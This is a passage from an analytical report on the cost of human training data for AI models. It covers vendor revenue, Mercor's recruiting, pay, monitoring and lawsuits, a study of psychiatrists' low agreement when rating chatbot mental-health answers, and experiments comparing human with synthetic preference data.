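Anthropic's budget is a second check. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of the company's projections, that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for everything else, including salaries, offices and marketing. A $1 billion data bill would fit within this, but a $2 billion bill would take up more than two-thirds of it and leave very little for staff, unless Anthropic counts some of its data spending in the $4.1 billion.

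If Anthropic spent $1 billion on human data, that would be about a quarter of its spending on research compute. The same sum would be about a ninth of OpenAI's research compute spending, which Epoch AI reports was projected to be around $9 billion for 2025. Even if the whole market for human data was worth the full $10 billion, that would be less than these two companies' research compute spending, which came to about $13 billion.

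### Totals for 2026

There is no reliable total for 2026, but the newer vendors' revenue rose quickly. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that by August annualised gross revenue was $2 billion at Mercor, more than $1 billion at Handshake and $500 million at micro1. Their combined rate was $750 million in autumn 2025, so it grew nearly fivefold in less than a year. Some of this business came from Scale. Dzieza and Field report that demand at Handshake tripled overnight when Meta bought its stake in Scale.

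These figures are the vendors' gross revenue. ZDNet Korea's *AI가 일자리 뺏는다더니…의사·변호사 몸값 더 뛰었다, 왜?* puts the contractors' share at 60% to 70%. Gross revenue is the right measure for a comparison with compute because it is what the developer pays.

Slator's *Global Data-for-AI Market Expected to Soar to $21.5 Billion by 2031* (2026) values the global market for AI data at $9.3 billion in 2026. The estimate covers datasets, data services, software platforms and licensed material that customers of any kind buy from outside suppliers. It is hard to reconcile with The Verge's figure, since Slator counts more kinds of buyer in a later year and still gets a smaller total. Slator calls its estimate indicative and leaves out work that laboratories do in-house, which could explain part of the gap.

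According to an Oxford Economics figure on a page published by Scale AI, data annotation contributed $5.7 billion to the American economy in 2024. This is a contribution to GDP, and the page also includes jobs at suppliers and jobs that depend on local spending, so the figure should not be read as the amount AI developers paid.

Spending on data is much lower in China. Huxiu's second article estimates the country's budget for advanced post-training data at a little over 1 billion to 2 billion yuan, or at most about $300 million. MiniMax and Z.ai, which are small compared with the American laboratories, together reported spending $357 million on research compute for periods that ended in 2025.

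## Mercor: recruiting, vetting and keeping expert evaluators

Mercor supplies AI developers with doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals who work by the hour as evaluators. Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha founded the company in 2023, when they were 19, to match American start-ups with software engineers abroad. *Meet the world’s youngest self-made billionaire* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Mercor's first client paid $500 a week for an engineer, who received about 70% of it. AI developers then started asking Mercor for experts who could produce training data, which became its main business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all been customers.

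Foody, the chief executive, often talks publicly about pay and supply, and journalists have interviewed many of his contractors. *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), Josh Dzieza's investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 people who produce AI training data. Most asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

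### From application to contract

One of them, whom Dzieza calls Katya, had worked in content marketing until AI took over much of the field. She found an advertisement on LinkedIn for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. It led to Mercor's website, which prompted her to turn on her camera and talk to an AI interviewer called Melvin. She thought this looked like a scam and closed the page. A few weeks later, still out of work, she was invited to apply and accepted. Melvin asked her specific questions about her CV.

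Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, had a similar interview in 2025. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* reports that when she described one of her cases, the interviewer asked for more detail about the parent, as her supervisors might have. She started work two weeks later.

Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors, reports that the interview takes 20 minutes and that candidates can retake it up to three times. Some roles also require a written exercise. A pass counts for other suitable roles, so a physician does not have to qualify again for each project.

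Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants, according to the Turkish news site Bianet. On Reddit, people with doctorates say they have never been given a contract and can see no pattern in who gets one. The low acceptance rate may reflect a large number of applicants more than a demanding test. Mercor pays $250 for a successful referral, and a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint says this has helped fill LinkedIn with its job postings.

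At that acceptance rate, Mercor needs 50 to 100 applicants for every contractor. According to Contrary Research, it had assessed 468,000 applicants and held more than 100,000 interviews by February 2025, so perhaps one applicant in five reached an interview. That is 11 to 21 interviews, or about four to seven hours of interviewing, for each person accepted. Using human recruiters for this would be expensive. With an AI interviewer, most of the time spent is the applicants' own, which Mercor doesn't pay for.

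Successful candidates then go through identity and background checks and sign a confidentiality agreement that also assigns intellectual property. Laura Kittel, an academic, told the Journal that she understood her contract to give an unnamed client free use of her existing and future papers. When she tried to amend it, Melvin emailed her that this was impossible. Mercor says the terms cover only material that a contractor chooses to use on a project.

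### Work, review and monitoring

On her first project, Katya joined several hundred people on Slack. They wrote prompts that a user might type, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Dzieza found that this chain of workers could be long, with some people writing rubrics, others grading the rubrics, and others using them to judge a model's answers.

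Kozak's project also divides the work among teams. Her team of 40 writes instructions for social-work tasks based on fictional cases, a second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds further information. For what Mercor calls "world-building", professionals act out the work of a firm and produce at least 100 documents. Another team then uses them to set tasks that a model will fail. One worker remembered spending 16 hours a day on such documents for several days.

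As models improve, it becomes harder to find tasks they can't do. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who works for Mercor's competitor Surge, writes problems that he believes no model will solve for two years. He then sees the latest ChatGPT answer them in half an hour, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article that draws on Foody's interview with Fast Company.

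Contractors must install a program called Insightful, which Dzieza reports records their working time to the second and monitors everything they do on the computer. Mercor may deduct time that the software classes as unproductive. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the software checks that people are working during the hours they bill and are not using AI to do the job. She said some had been caught doing so.

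But the time limits can push evaluators to do what the software is meant to prevent. One retail expert's limit fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompt so that they could not answer it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI and had it make the prompt sound more human.

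Chris, a former television writer, dealt with the time limits by working some of the time unpaid. He turned the timer off while he read instructions and when he went over the limit. He had seen colleagues mention on Slack that a task had taken too long and then disappear from the project the next day. Mercor's records would therefore show his tasks taking less time than they did.

Mercor also uses language models to check work. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, recorded in October 2025, Foody said models helped catch experts who were tired or making little effort. Such checks can go wrong. Dagens PS describes a worker at an unnamed company who lost an account and $3,000 in unpaid earnings over a cheating accusation that the worker denied.

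### How projects end

Two days after Katya started, Mercor paused her project, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled. She had been saving for the first and last month's rent on a flat. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes after she signed. On that project, tasks appeared at short notice and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. A later project resembled her first but paid $8 an hour less and also required her to defeat the model in the same amount of time.

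Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed said that projects became more demanding while deadlines got shorter and pay fell. Mercor replaced people who could not keep up. Chris waited months between jobs. Mimi, a screenwriter, heard for five weeks that a project was about to start. Almost Social (2026), a blog that quotes from Dzieza's investigation, includes a Slack exchange in which one worker asked how long some tasks would last and another replied, "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not."

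Bianet reports a similar case, that of Victoria, a communications expert hired by a broker it does not name. The client cut the time allowed for each task, and the number of workers tripled. Her hours fell from 20 a week to three in her last two weeks combined, and she left after a little over two months. After a project called Musen, which had about 5,000 workers, Mercor offered a new one at a lower rate, explaining that it would have "steadier task volumes" and a higher limit on weekly hours, according to AI Productivity, a website that is openly scornful of the company. Someone whose rate falls by 20% can earn the same by working 25% more hours, if that much work is available.

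Other contractors are content. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) profiles Alice Chiao, a physician who wants medical chatbots to be safe and accurate. Sara Kubik, a lawyer, told the Journal that she finds the work rewarding and uses it to fill slow months. Kozak earns as much from 20 hours a week at Mercor as from 40 hours in her school job. The irregular hours suit these three because they have another profession to rely on, but can ruin people like Katya and Chris, who had lost most of their usual work.

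Even a well-run project is temporary, because a developer has no reason to keep paying for a skill once its model has learned it. The extract from Dzieza's article on Longreads ends with a warning that workers will eventually run out of skills to sell.

### Pay by profession

Mercor's average pay has risen, but rates vary widely. The table includes Bloomberg's figures from November 2025, quoted in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. The latest rates come from Dagens PS, which took them from Mercor's website and job advertisements some time after June 2026.

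| Date | Work | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | average for all experts | $85 | Contrary Research |
| November 2025 | contract roles, including medical secretaries, film directors and private detectives | $20 to $185 | Slashdot |
| January 2026 | dermatologists | up to $250 | Mint |
| January 2026 | poets | up to $150 | Mint |
| January 2026 | job advertised as video editing | up to $45 | Mint |
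| After June 2026 | doctors | $110 to $250 | Dagens PS |
| After June 2026 | finance experts | $60 to $180 | Dagens PS |
| After June 2026 | lawyers | $60 to $150 | Dagens PS |
| After June 2026 | average for all experts | $111 | Dagens PS |

Foody gave Fast Company a slightly higher average of about $125. All of these figures come from the company or its advertisements, and an advertised rate does not guarantee many hours of work. They are also well above the industry average for AI trainers, which is $31 an hour according to Mercor's own summary of data from job sites. Foody explained the $150 rate for a poet by saying that the model can use what it learns with billions of users.

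### Do the payouts match the revenue?

By August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. At that rate, contractors would receive about $1.46 billion a year, or about 73% of Mercor's gross revenue, which had passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June.

This is a little above the 60% to 70% that ZDNet Korea gives as the contractors' share, but revenue probably grew between June and August. At that share, the payouts imply annual gross revenue of $2.1 billion to $2.4 billion. If Mercor pays $4 million only on working days, contractors receive about half of the June revenue rate, which is further from ZDNet Korea's range.

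Contrary Research says Mercor adds about 35% to contractors' pay, but elsewhere it calls this figure a "take rate", which normally means a share of the customer's bill. Contractors would get 74% of the bill if the figure is a markup and 65% if it is a take rate. The payouts don't show which is right.

The June rate is also far higher than Mercor's earnings over the first half of the year. Dagens PS reports that annualised gross revenue reached $1 billion four months before it reached $2 billion, while Bianet gives the earlier figure as $760 million. If revenue grew at a steady monthly rate from January to June, gross revenue for the half-year would be about $680 million using the Dagens PS figure and $590 million using Bianet's.

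Mercor's reported payouts and revenue for October 2025 do not agree. Contrary Research reports that Mercor paid contractors more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year, when its annualised revenue was $450 million. Even if it paid them only on working days, they would have received 87% of revenue. The daily figure may reflect an unusually busy period. It fits better with Mercor's revenue in February 2026, when Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026) still repeated it.

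### Are experts scarce, or only their hours?

At $111 an hour, $4 million a day pays for about 36,000 hours of work, or 4,500 eight-hour shifts. Split among 30,000 contractors, that is 1.2 hours a day each, or a little over eight hours a week. About 6,300 people working full time, five days a week, could do the same work.

The number of contractors is the least reliable figure in this calculation. Mercor was already said to have 30,000 in October 2025, and the reported number has barely changed while daily payouts have more than doubled. Sources also count different things. The Journal reports that Mercor hired over 30,000 people during 2025, while Dzieza reports that about 30,000 work on the platform each week. If the true number is now higher, the average contractor works even less.

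Contractors' hours also vary widely, which an average doesn't show. Fortune (2026) reports that some work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. Melania Poonacha, a hospital doctor in San Francisco, works 50 to 60 hours a week and adds about 10 for Mercor on her days off. Higher pay might get a few more hours from her at most. Victoria, by contrast, kept refreshing her screen, hoping for a task.

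Foody told Fast Company that demand from AI laboratories is three to four times what Mercor can supply. If he is right, the laboratories want 108,000 to 144,000 hours of work a day. Mercor's 30,000 contractors could provide this by working 25 to 34 hours a week each. Dagens PS also reports that Mercor has more than 100,000 experts in its network, who could meet the same demand by working eight to ten hours a week each.

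There is no general shortage of qualified people. Mercor says it rejects at least 98% of applicants, and it has cut pay on some projects, which it would be unlikely to do if it were short of people for them. There may still be a severe shortage of hours from particular specialists. The best dermatologists, for example, already have jobs, and a laboratory that needs them cannot use surplus screenwriters instead.

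The growth in total hours also suggests that supply can respond. The October 2025 payouts would have bought about 17,600 hours a day at $85 an hour. By summer 2026 daily hours had doubled, while average pay had risen by 31%. If the October payouts were overstated, hours grew even faster. Some of the rise in pay may come from hiring more doctors and fewer generalists, so it does not show how much Mercor had to raise the rate for any one profession.

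In Barber and Denain's interviews, the founder who thought experts easier to find than to manage said the main bottleneck was keeping quality up while producing more. Another founder said this was what held back the company's revenue. A researcher at a newer laboratory found it hard to recruit people who could oversee the contractors, motivate them and check their work. To write good tasks, experts also need to know how people use the models and where the models fail, as well as knowing their own profession.

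Foody has a commercial reason to emphasise the scarcity of experts. Mercor sells access to them, so a shortage supports its prices and gives investors a reason to expect growth. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), he announced a $750 million funding round that valued the company at $20 billion. Contrary Research had estimated that he owned 22% of Mercor, a stake worth about $4.4 billion at the new valuation if later funding had not diluted it.

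In the same post, Foody refers to "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train AI models. If $4 million a day were split among five million people, each would get 80 cents, so most of them cannot be doing regular work. The number may include everyone who has applied. At a 2% acceptance rate, five million applicants would yield 100,000 experts, roughly the network size that Dagens PS gives.

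Barber and Denain's interviewees are not neutral either, since many run start-ups that build training environments and are paid partly for quality control. The 18 interviewees are anonymous, and their views may not apply to every kind of expert work. Still, the two accounts are compatible if Foody means hours of vetted, supervised work from the right specialists. Mercor can be short of those hours while thousands of its contractors wait for work.

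One founder told Barber and Denain that the main value of the large vendors is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a lab could hire. This speed also helps explain why vendors keep so many people waiting for work. A large idle workforce lets Mercor start a project within hours, and since Mercor does not pay people to wait, the contractors bear most of the cost of the idle time.

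### What early departure adds to the cost

The formula for loaded cost gives a rough idea of how much turnover matters to the buyer. Suppose a task takes 3.5 paid hours, the limit the retail expert ended up with, at Mercor's average pay of $111 an hour. If contractors receive 65% of what the developer is billed, the mark-up on their pay is 54%, so the developer pays about $171 an hour.

The remaining values are assumptions. One evaluator completes each task (k = 1), and 80% of tasks pass the checks (*a* = 0.8). The mark-up already covers recruiting, so F includes only the time a new evaluator spends learning the project. Five paid hours of learning would cost $854.

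| How long the evaluator stays | Paid hours | Tasks completed (N) | Cost per accepted task | Added by learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinitely | no limit | no limit | $747 | 0% |
| Six months at 20 hours a week | 520 | 147 | $754 | 1% |
| About two months, like Victoria | 143 | 39 | $774 | 4% |
| Two eight-hour days, like Katya on her first project | 16 | 3 | $1,087 | 45% |

Victoria's hours are an estimate, assuming she worked 20 hours a week for seven weeks and then the three hours she billed in her last two weeks. The percentages depend only on the hours, so they would be the same at any pay rate.

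Early departure is therefore expensive when people leave within days, but adds little to the cost once they have stayed for a couple of months. The result for very short projects depends heavily on the learning time. If Katya had needed ten paid hours to learn the work, she would have finished fewer than two tasks, and each accepted task would have cost about $2,000. For someone who stayed as long as Victoria, doubling the learning time would raise the extra cost only from 4% to 8%.

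In most cases, checking the work costs more than replacing the people. A reviewer who spent one hour on each task at the same rate would add 29% to the cost, and a fall in the accepted share from 80% to 60% would add a third. These comparisons rest on assumed values, but they agree with what Barber and Denain's interviewees said about where the difficulty lies. They also leave out a benefit of keeping evaluators, who may work faster or better with experience, as Meta found with Llama 2.

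Shorter time limits appear to save a lot of money. Cutting a task from 8 hours to 3.5 lowers its cost by 56%, and the buyer still pays less per accepted task unless the share accepted falls from 80% to below 35%. The risk is that the checks accept work they should reject, such as a prompt written with ChatGPT's help, and the buyer pays an expert's rate for it. If one accepted task in ten were undetected AI work, each human one would cost 11% more than the buyer thought. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how common this is.

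Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on inference, the computing used to run AI models, as on employee salaries. He does not say how much of the inference spending goes on interviewing or checking contractors, and the salaries exclude contractors, who cost far more than the company's small staff. Even so, part of what customers pay for human data goes on computing, which blurs the line between human and computing costs.

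### Lawsuits and the data breach

The hourly price excludes some costs because contractors currently bear them. In October 2025, AI trainers filed a class action in California against Mercor and OpenAI. They allege that the companies misclassified employees as independent contractors, failed to pay overtime, denied them required meal breaks and put intrusive monitoring software on their computers. According to Contrary Research, the plaintiffs seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

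Other vendors have faced similar claims. Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle a case that included claims over unpaid time spent waiting for tasks, and that workers are suing Surge over wages and classification. If courts made Mercor treat its contractors as employees, it would owe overtime and payroll taxes and might have to pay for waiting time. Contrary Research thinks this could wipe out Mercor's margin. If Mercor instead passed the cost on to laboratories, a 10% rise in labour costs would add about 6.5% to their bills, because contractors' pay makes up about 65% of the total.

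Mercor also suffered a security breach in 2026. It began with an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting applications to AI services, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and published samples of what it said was stolen data. The samples included Slack material and two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected, but would not comment on whether anyone had accessed or misused contractors' or customers' data.

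Contractors filed several federal class actions in April. Bianet writes that the breach exposed recorded interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers, which is more than Mercor has confirmed. Mercor collects much of this material to vet and monitor people, so its quality-control methods have also made a breach more harmful.

According to WIRED's sources, Meta stopped all its work with Mercor indefinitely, and other laboratories began to reconsider theirs. Mercor kept growing after the breach, and its gross revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June. But the breach gave laboratories another reason to hire evaluators directly. A founder had already told Barber and Denain that there was "substantially more in-housing", partly to avoid vendors' margins and partly to keep training plans secret. xAI and Anthropic both advertise for people to build training environments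 in-house. If contractors receive 65% of the bill, a laboratory could save up to 35% by hiring them directly, but it would then have to find, manage and check the experts itself.

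## When experts disagree: a study of mental-health safety ratings

A developer that has hired good experts still has to decide how far to trust one expert's rating. If two psychiatrists score the same answer very differently, the developer can choose between their ratings or pay for more, which raises the total cost in proportion to the number of ratings.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured expert disagreement in mental health, where mistakes can be fatal. They asked three psychiatrists to rate chatbots' answers to people in distress and found very little agreement.

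### The raters and their task

The psychiatrists had 4, 8 and 13 years of clinical experience, and all had trained in the United States. The researchers deliberately chose people who differed in specialty, theoretical orientation and the patients they treated, which may have made disagreement more likely.

The research team wrote 90 messages that a user might send to a chatbot. The messages covered ten risks, such as the chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts or going along with a delusion, and varied in how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. A drinking problem, for example, could appear as a vague remark about an after-work routine or as a plain statement about drinking far more than before. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message, giving 360 answers.

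Each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors. Two concerned safety and covered the severity and likelihood of possible harm. The other six were correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical usefulness and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the answer conveyed the limits of an AI and the need for professional help. Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on other examples. They did not know which model had written which answer. The researchers interviewed each psychiatrist afterwards.

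### What the agreement statistics mean

The main statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It splits the variation in ratings into real differences between answers, differences in how strict the raters are, and everything else.

ICC = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(raters) + V(error)]

An ICC of 1 means the score depends only on the answer, and an ICC of 0 means the scores carry no information about which answers are better. Jafari and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below 0.40 is poor. For a single psychiatrist, the ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, with a simple average of 0.21 across the eight factors. The paper's pooled ICC is higher, at 0.269, probably because pooling also counts differences between factors as real variation.

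A second statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the disagreement between raters with what chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The pooled alpha was 0.147, and for boundaries it was −0.203, which is worse than chance. Alpha fell below zero because the three psychiatrists used such different parts of the scale. They still ranked the answers in a slightly similar order, since the ICC for the same ratings is slightly positive. This contradicts Jafari and colleagues' interpretation that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others tended to score it low.

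Both statistics also depend on how varied the answers are. Most of these answers scored well on safety (the raters' averages lay between 3.9 and 4.8), which left few real differences to detect. The disagreement looks milder when measured in points, since a typical rating was about half a point from the three raters' average. Low reliability is still a problem for developers, because they are paying to learn which answers are better.

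### Where the psychiatrists disagreed most

Experts disagreed most on answers about hallucinations, with an average deviation of 0.602 points, and suicidal thoughts, with 0.598. They disagreed least on ADHD, with 0.461. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is about a seventh of a point and is statistically significant. The abstract ranks suicide and self-harm first, which differs slightly from the paper's table, but seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm.

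The differences between factors were much larger. On boundaries, the psychiatrist the paper calls Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Rater A gave 170 answers a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. In the interviews, Rater C explained that a high mark required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

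In interviews, the psychiatrists also revealed wider differences. Rater A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Rater B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat and not try again. Rater C stressed culture and how little a chatbot knows about the user's circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that training the raters for longer might only teach them to conform.

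This explanation is convincing for boundaries but less so for the other factors. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would have changed their own ratings a week later. Asking each to repeat a few dozen ratings would have given a rough estimate.

One supporting argument also seems to rest on a misreading. In the paper's rubric, a 5 on the two harm factors means no foreseeable harm, but the researchers take Rater C's high scores on them as a sign that Rater C saw more danger than the other raters, which would fit Rater C's low scores elsewhere. Rater C either thought the answers were safer than the other raters did or used the scale backwards, which would be ordinary measurement error.

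### The cost of averaging

Suppose for now that disagreement is random. Let ρ be the reliability of one rater, so that a share ρ of the variation in ratings is real and 1 − ρ is noise. Averaging k independent raters leaves the real part alone and divides the noise by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

R = ρ / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k] = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With three raters and the pooled ρ of 0.269, this gives 0.525, exactly the figure in the paper. Solving for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a target:

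k = R(1 − ρ) / [ρ(1 − R)]

If ρ is 0.2, close to the average across the eight factors, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes 16 raters and raises the labour cost sixteenfold. Reaching 0.9 would take 36 raters. The table applies the formula to some of the study's factors.

| Factor | One rater (ρ) | Raters needed for 0.6 | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 4 | 10 |
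| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 7 | 18 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 8 | 21 |
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 16 | 42 |

A psychiatrist who spent five minutes on each answer would take 30 hours to rate all 360 once. At the $110 to $250 an hour that Mercor advertises for doctors, this would cost $3,300 to $7,500 per psychiatrist, or $53,000 to $120,000 for sixteen, before the vendor's mark-up.

A developer does not always need to pay for repeat ratings. A reward model learns from thousands of ratings, so random errors on similar answers partly cancel out even if each answer has only one rater. OpenAI relied on this to some extent when it bought single ratings for most of InstructGPT's comparisons. Repeat ratings matter more when the developer needs each item's verdict to be right, as in a safety test or a set of reference answers for checking other evaluators.

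### When the disagreement is about principle

When rating errors are not random, averaging can misrepresent the raters' judgments. If Rater A gives an answer a 4 for boundaries and Rater C gives it a 2, the average is 3. Under the rubric, a 3 describes an answer that has a partial disclaimer but is still a little too directive, which is not what either psychiatrist thought.

Hiring more psychiatrists would not resolve this disagreement. If half of the profession shares Rater A's view and half shares Rater C's, a large panel's average rating will be near 3. The formula is still correct in a narrow sense, because a second large panel from the same profession would reach about the same average. But that average depends on how many psychiatrists with each view the developer happens to recruit, and it doesn't show whether a chatbot should announce that it is an AI.

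Subtracting each rater's average score, which corrects for strictness without requiring new ratings, also does little here. Rater C gave nearly every answer the same score, so almost nothing remains after the subtraction.

What the developer should do instead depends on why it hired the psychiatrists. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, evaluators stand in for the designers, as they did for InstructGPT, and the designers can overrule them. If the psychiatrists had this role, the developer could easily settle the argument over boundaries by adding one sentence to the instructions, and it would then be taking responsibility for the rule.

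Evaluators can also supply evidence. If the question is factual, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, disagreement means somebody is wrong. Extra raters then help if they do better than chance and don't all make the same mistakes. Sixteen doctors who learned from the same outdated textbook are little better than one. If the evidence concerns a community's views, such as what people find offensive, the developer should instead keep the full range of opinion from a representative sample.

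The third role is authority, in which evaluators settle a question because of whom they represent, as a legislature does. Disagreement is normal in this role, and a vote can decide the matter without proving the minority wrong. According to Coyne, this authority comes partly from choosing people at random or making them representative of the public. Three psychiatrists picked by a research team don't have it. Patients and their families may have a better claim to a say in how much risk a chatbot should take with a suicidal user, and recruiting them is a different job from recruiting experts.

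Coyne recommends using different processes for different types of question. In the psychiatrists' study, correctness could remain a matter of evidence, where paying for repeat ratings makes sense, while boundaries would become a policy decision. This could save a great deal of money, because averaging needs the most raters for boundaries and achieves the least there.

To keep the experts' differences visible, Jafari and colleagues suggest that evaluators state their clinical approach before they start, and that developers store ratings by approach and send the most disputed cases for human review. This avoids a false consensus, but the developer needs enough raters from each approach and still has to choose how the model will behave.

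### Clinicians who did agree

Other studies show that clinicians can agree well on closely related work. The best comparison is *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). Six clinicians at the mental-health company Spring Health judged how chatbots behaved in 90 simulated conversations, most of which involved some risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their alpha was 0.77. If we use that as a rough value for ρ, two raters would be enough to reach 0.8.

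The clinicians filled in a form with 30 items about specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts or gave details of a crisis service, instead of giving marks out of five for general qualities. They had training beforehand and feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. The conversations also varied more in quality, with 24% of ratings in the most harmful category and 31% in the best, so there were more real differences to find.

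The three clinicians were unanimous in only about 75% of cases, and Bentley and colleagues warn that the raters' shared employer may have inflated their agreement. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", partly because a single item on the form could move a rating from one extreme to the other.

Two other studies suggest that specific questions produce more agreement. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reports agreement of 0.82 on whether an answer named a specific source of help, and 0.64 on whether it directly recognised the danger. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), pairs of clinicians gave identical answers to 89.4% of the main rubric items but agreed on the severity of suicide risk 65.7% of the time. The *K-Bench* figures are raw percentages,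 which include agreement by chance.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's own figures. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. With only two options, two raters who guessed would agree at least half the time if both chose "undesirable" at the same rate. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a score of at most 0.42 to 0.54, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

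*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) reports the highest agreement. Three psychiatrists sorted posts from a suicide forum into four levels of risk, and agreement between each pair was 0.94 to 0.96 on a chance-corrected measure that gives partial credit for near misses. The psychiatrists had no joint training, but they all worked in one hospital department and rated only 20 posts for this check. They were also judging the danger to the writer, a more familiar task for psychiatrists than judging a chatbot.

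Experts can agree on specific questions about a response and still disagree about what a good response is. Whoever writes the rating form has already decided which behaviour matters. Rater A and Rater C could probably agree on whether a chatbot had said it was an AI, but still disagree about whether it should have. A detailed form moves that argument to the drafting stage, so the developer has to deal with it once instead of on every item. But if the form is wrong, every rating will repeat the mistake, and high agreement between raters will make it hard to notice.

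Jafari and colleagues present their result as proof that such disagreement can happen and call for replication with other panels. Three people using a new rubric on single answers cannot establish how common it is. Psychiatry is also an unusually hard case. In field trials of its standard diagnostic manual, chance-corrected agreement on diagnoses ranged from 0.20 to 0.78. The result does not suggest that checking code or arithmetic would cost sixteen times as much, but it gives developers a reason to measure agreement before buying labels in bulk, especially where experts cannot see how their advice turns out.

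## Replacing human labels with model judgements: two experiments

A developer that cannot afford sixteen ratings of every answer can ask a model to rate the answers instead. This costs about a cent per comparison, while a crowd worker costs about a dollar. Two experiments show how useful such AI feedback is. The first compared human and model-made data on equal budgets, and the second used a small amount of human work to guide a very large amount of automatic labelling.

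### What equal budgets bought

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained each of three small base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) to give helpful answers and, separately, to summarise Reddit posts. Every run began with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and ended with direct preference optimisation on the preference pairs.

The best human data for helpfulness came from HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared assistants' answers under explicit guidelines. For summaries, the researchers used TL;DR, a set of human preferences that OpenAI collected in 2020. To make the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 took on a random persona and wrote a prompt, then two candidate answers. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared the two answers 32 times, and the majority vote determined the preferred answer.

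Banerjee and colleagues priced a human example at $1.30. A synthetic example cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, so human data was about 127 times as expensive for helpfulness and 67 times for summaries. The table shows how many examples each budget buys at those prices, with the synthetic counts rounded. The study also included budgets of $200 and $300.

| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic helpfulness examples | Synthetic summary examples |
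|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Another model, gpt-oss-20b, judged each trained model's answers against reference answers on 2,048 test prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

Synthetic data brought most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars, and then the gains levelled off. Too much could make a model worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 tier, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

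These budgets bought only a few hundred human examples, which hardly improved the models. On helpfulness, human data beat the best result from synthetic data only at $13,000, and only for Llama and Qwen. On summaries it never did. Llama's best win rate there, for example, was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well before training, with a win rate of 41%. That fell to 20% with $300 of human data, and Qwen needed about 6,000 examples, or $7,800, to recover.

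Mixing human and synthetic data did not help either. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. Synthetic examples are so cheap that 5% of the budget bought almost seven of them for every human one. In nearly every case the mixture did worse than the better source alone, and in several it did worse than both. For Llama's summaries, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%.

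### How far the result reaches

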